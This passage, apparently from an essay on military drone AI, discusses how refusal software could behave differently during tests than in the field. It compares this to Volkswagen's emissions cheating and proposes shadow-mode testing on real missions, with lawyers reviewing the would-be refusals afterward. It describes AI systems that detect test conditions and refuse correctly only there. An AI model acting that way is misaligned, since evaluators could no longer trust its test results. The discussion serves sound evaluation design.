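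Software can behave differently in a test without understanding that it is in one. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. The neural network that processes a drone's camera images might accidentally learn to associate motionless figures without body heat with a test range, and a general-purpose model could recognize the range from a map. Either might then refuse whenever it should on the range but fail to do so elsewhere.

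One way round this is to run the refusal software on real missions without giving it any control over the weapon. Crews would fly their existing drones as usual while the software recorded which orders it would have refused, and lawyers would review those cases afterwards. Because the streets and orders would be real, this should give a good estimate of false refusals. It would be much less useful for estimating how many bad orders the software misses, because bad orders are rare and some never come to light. The method also suits a separate governor better than a general model that plans its own attacks, since that model's record of what it would have refused is only another statement about how it would act.
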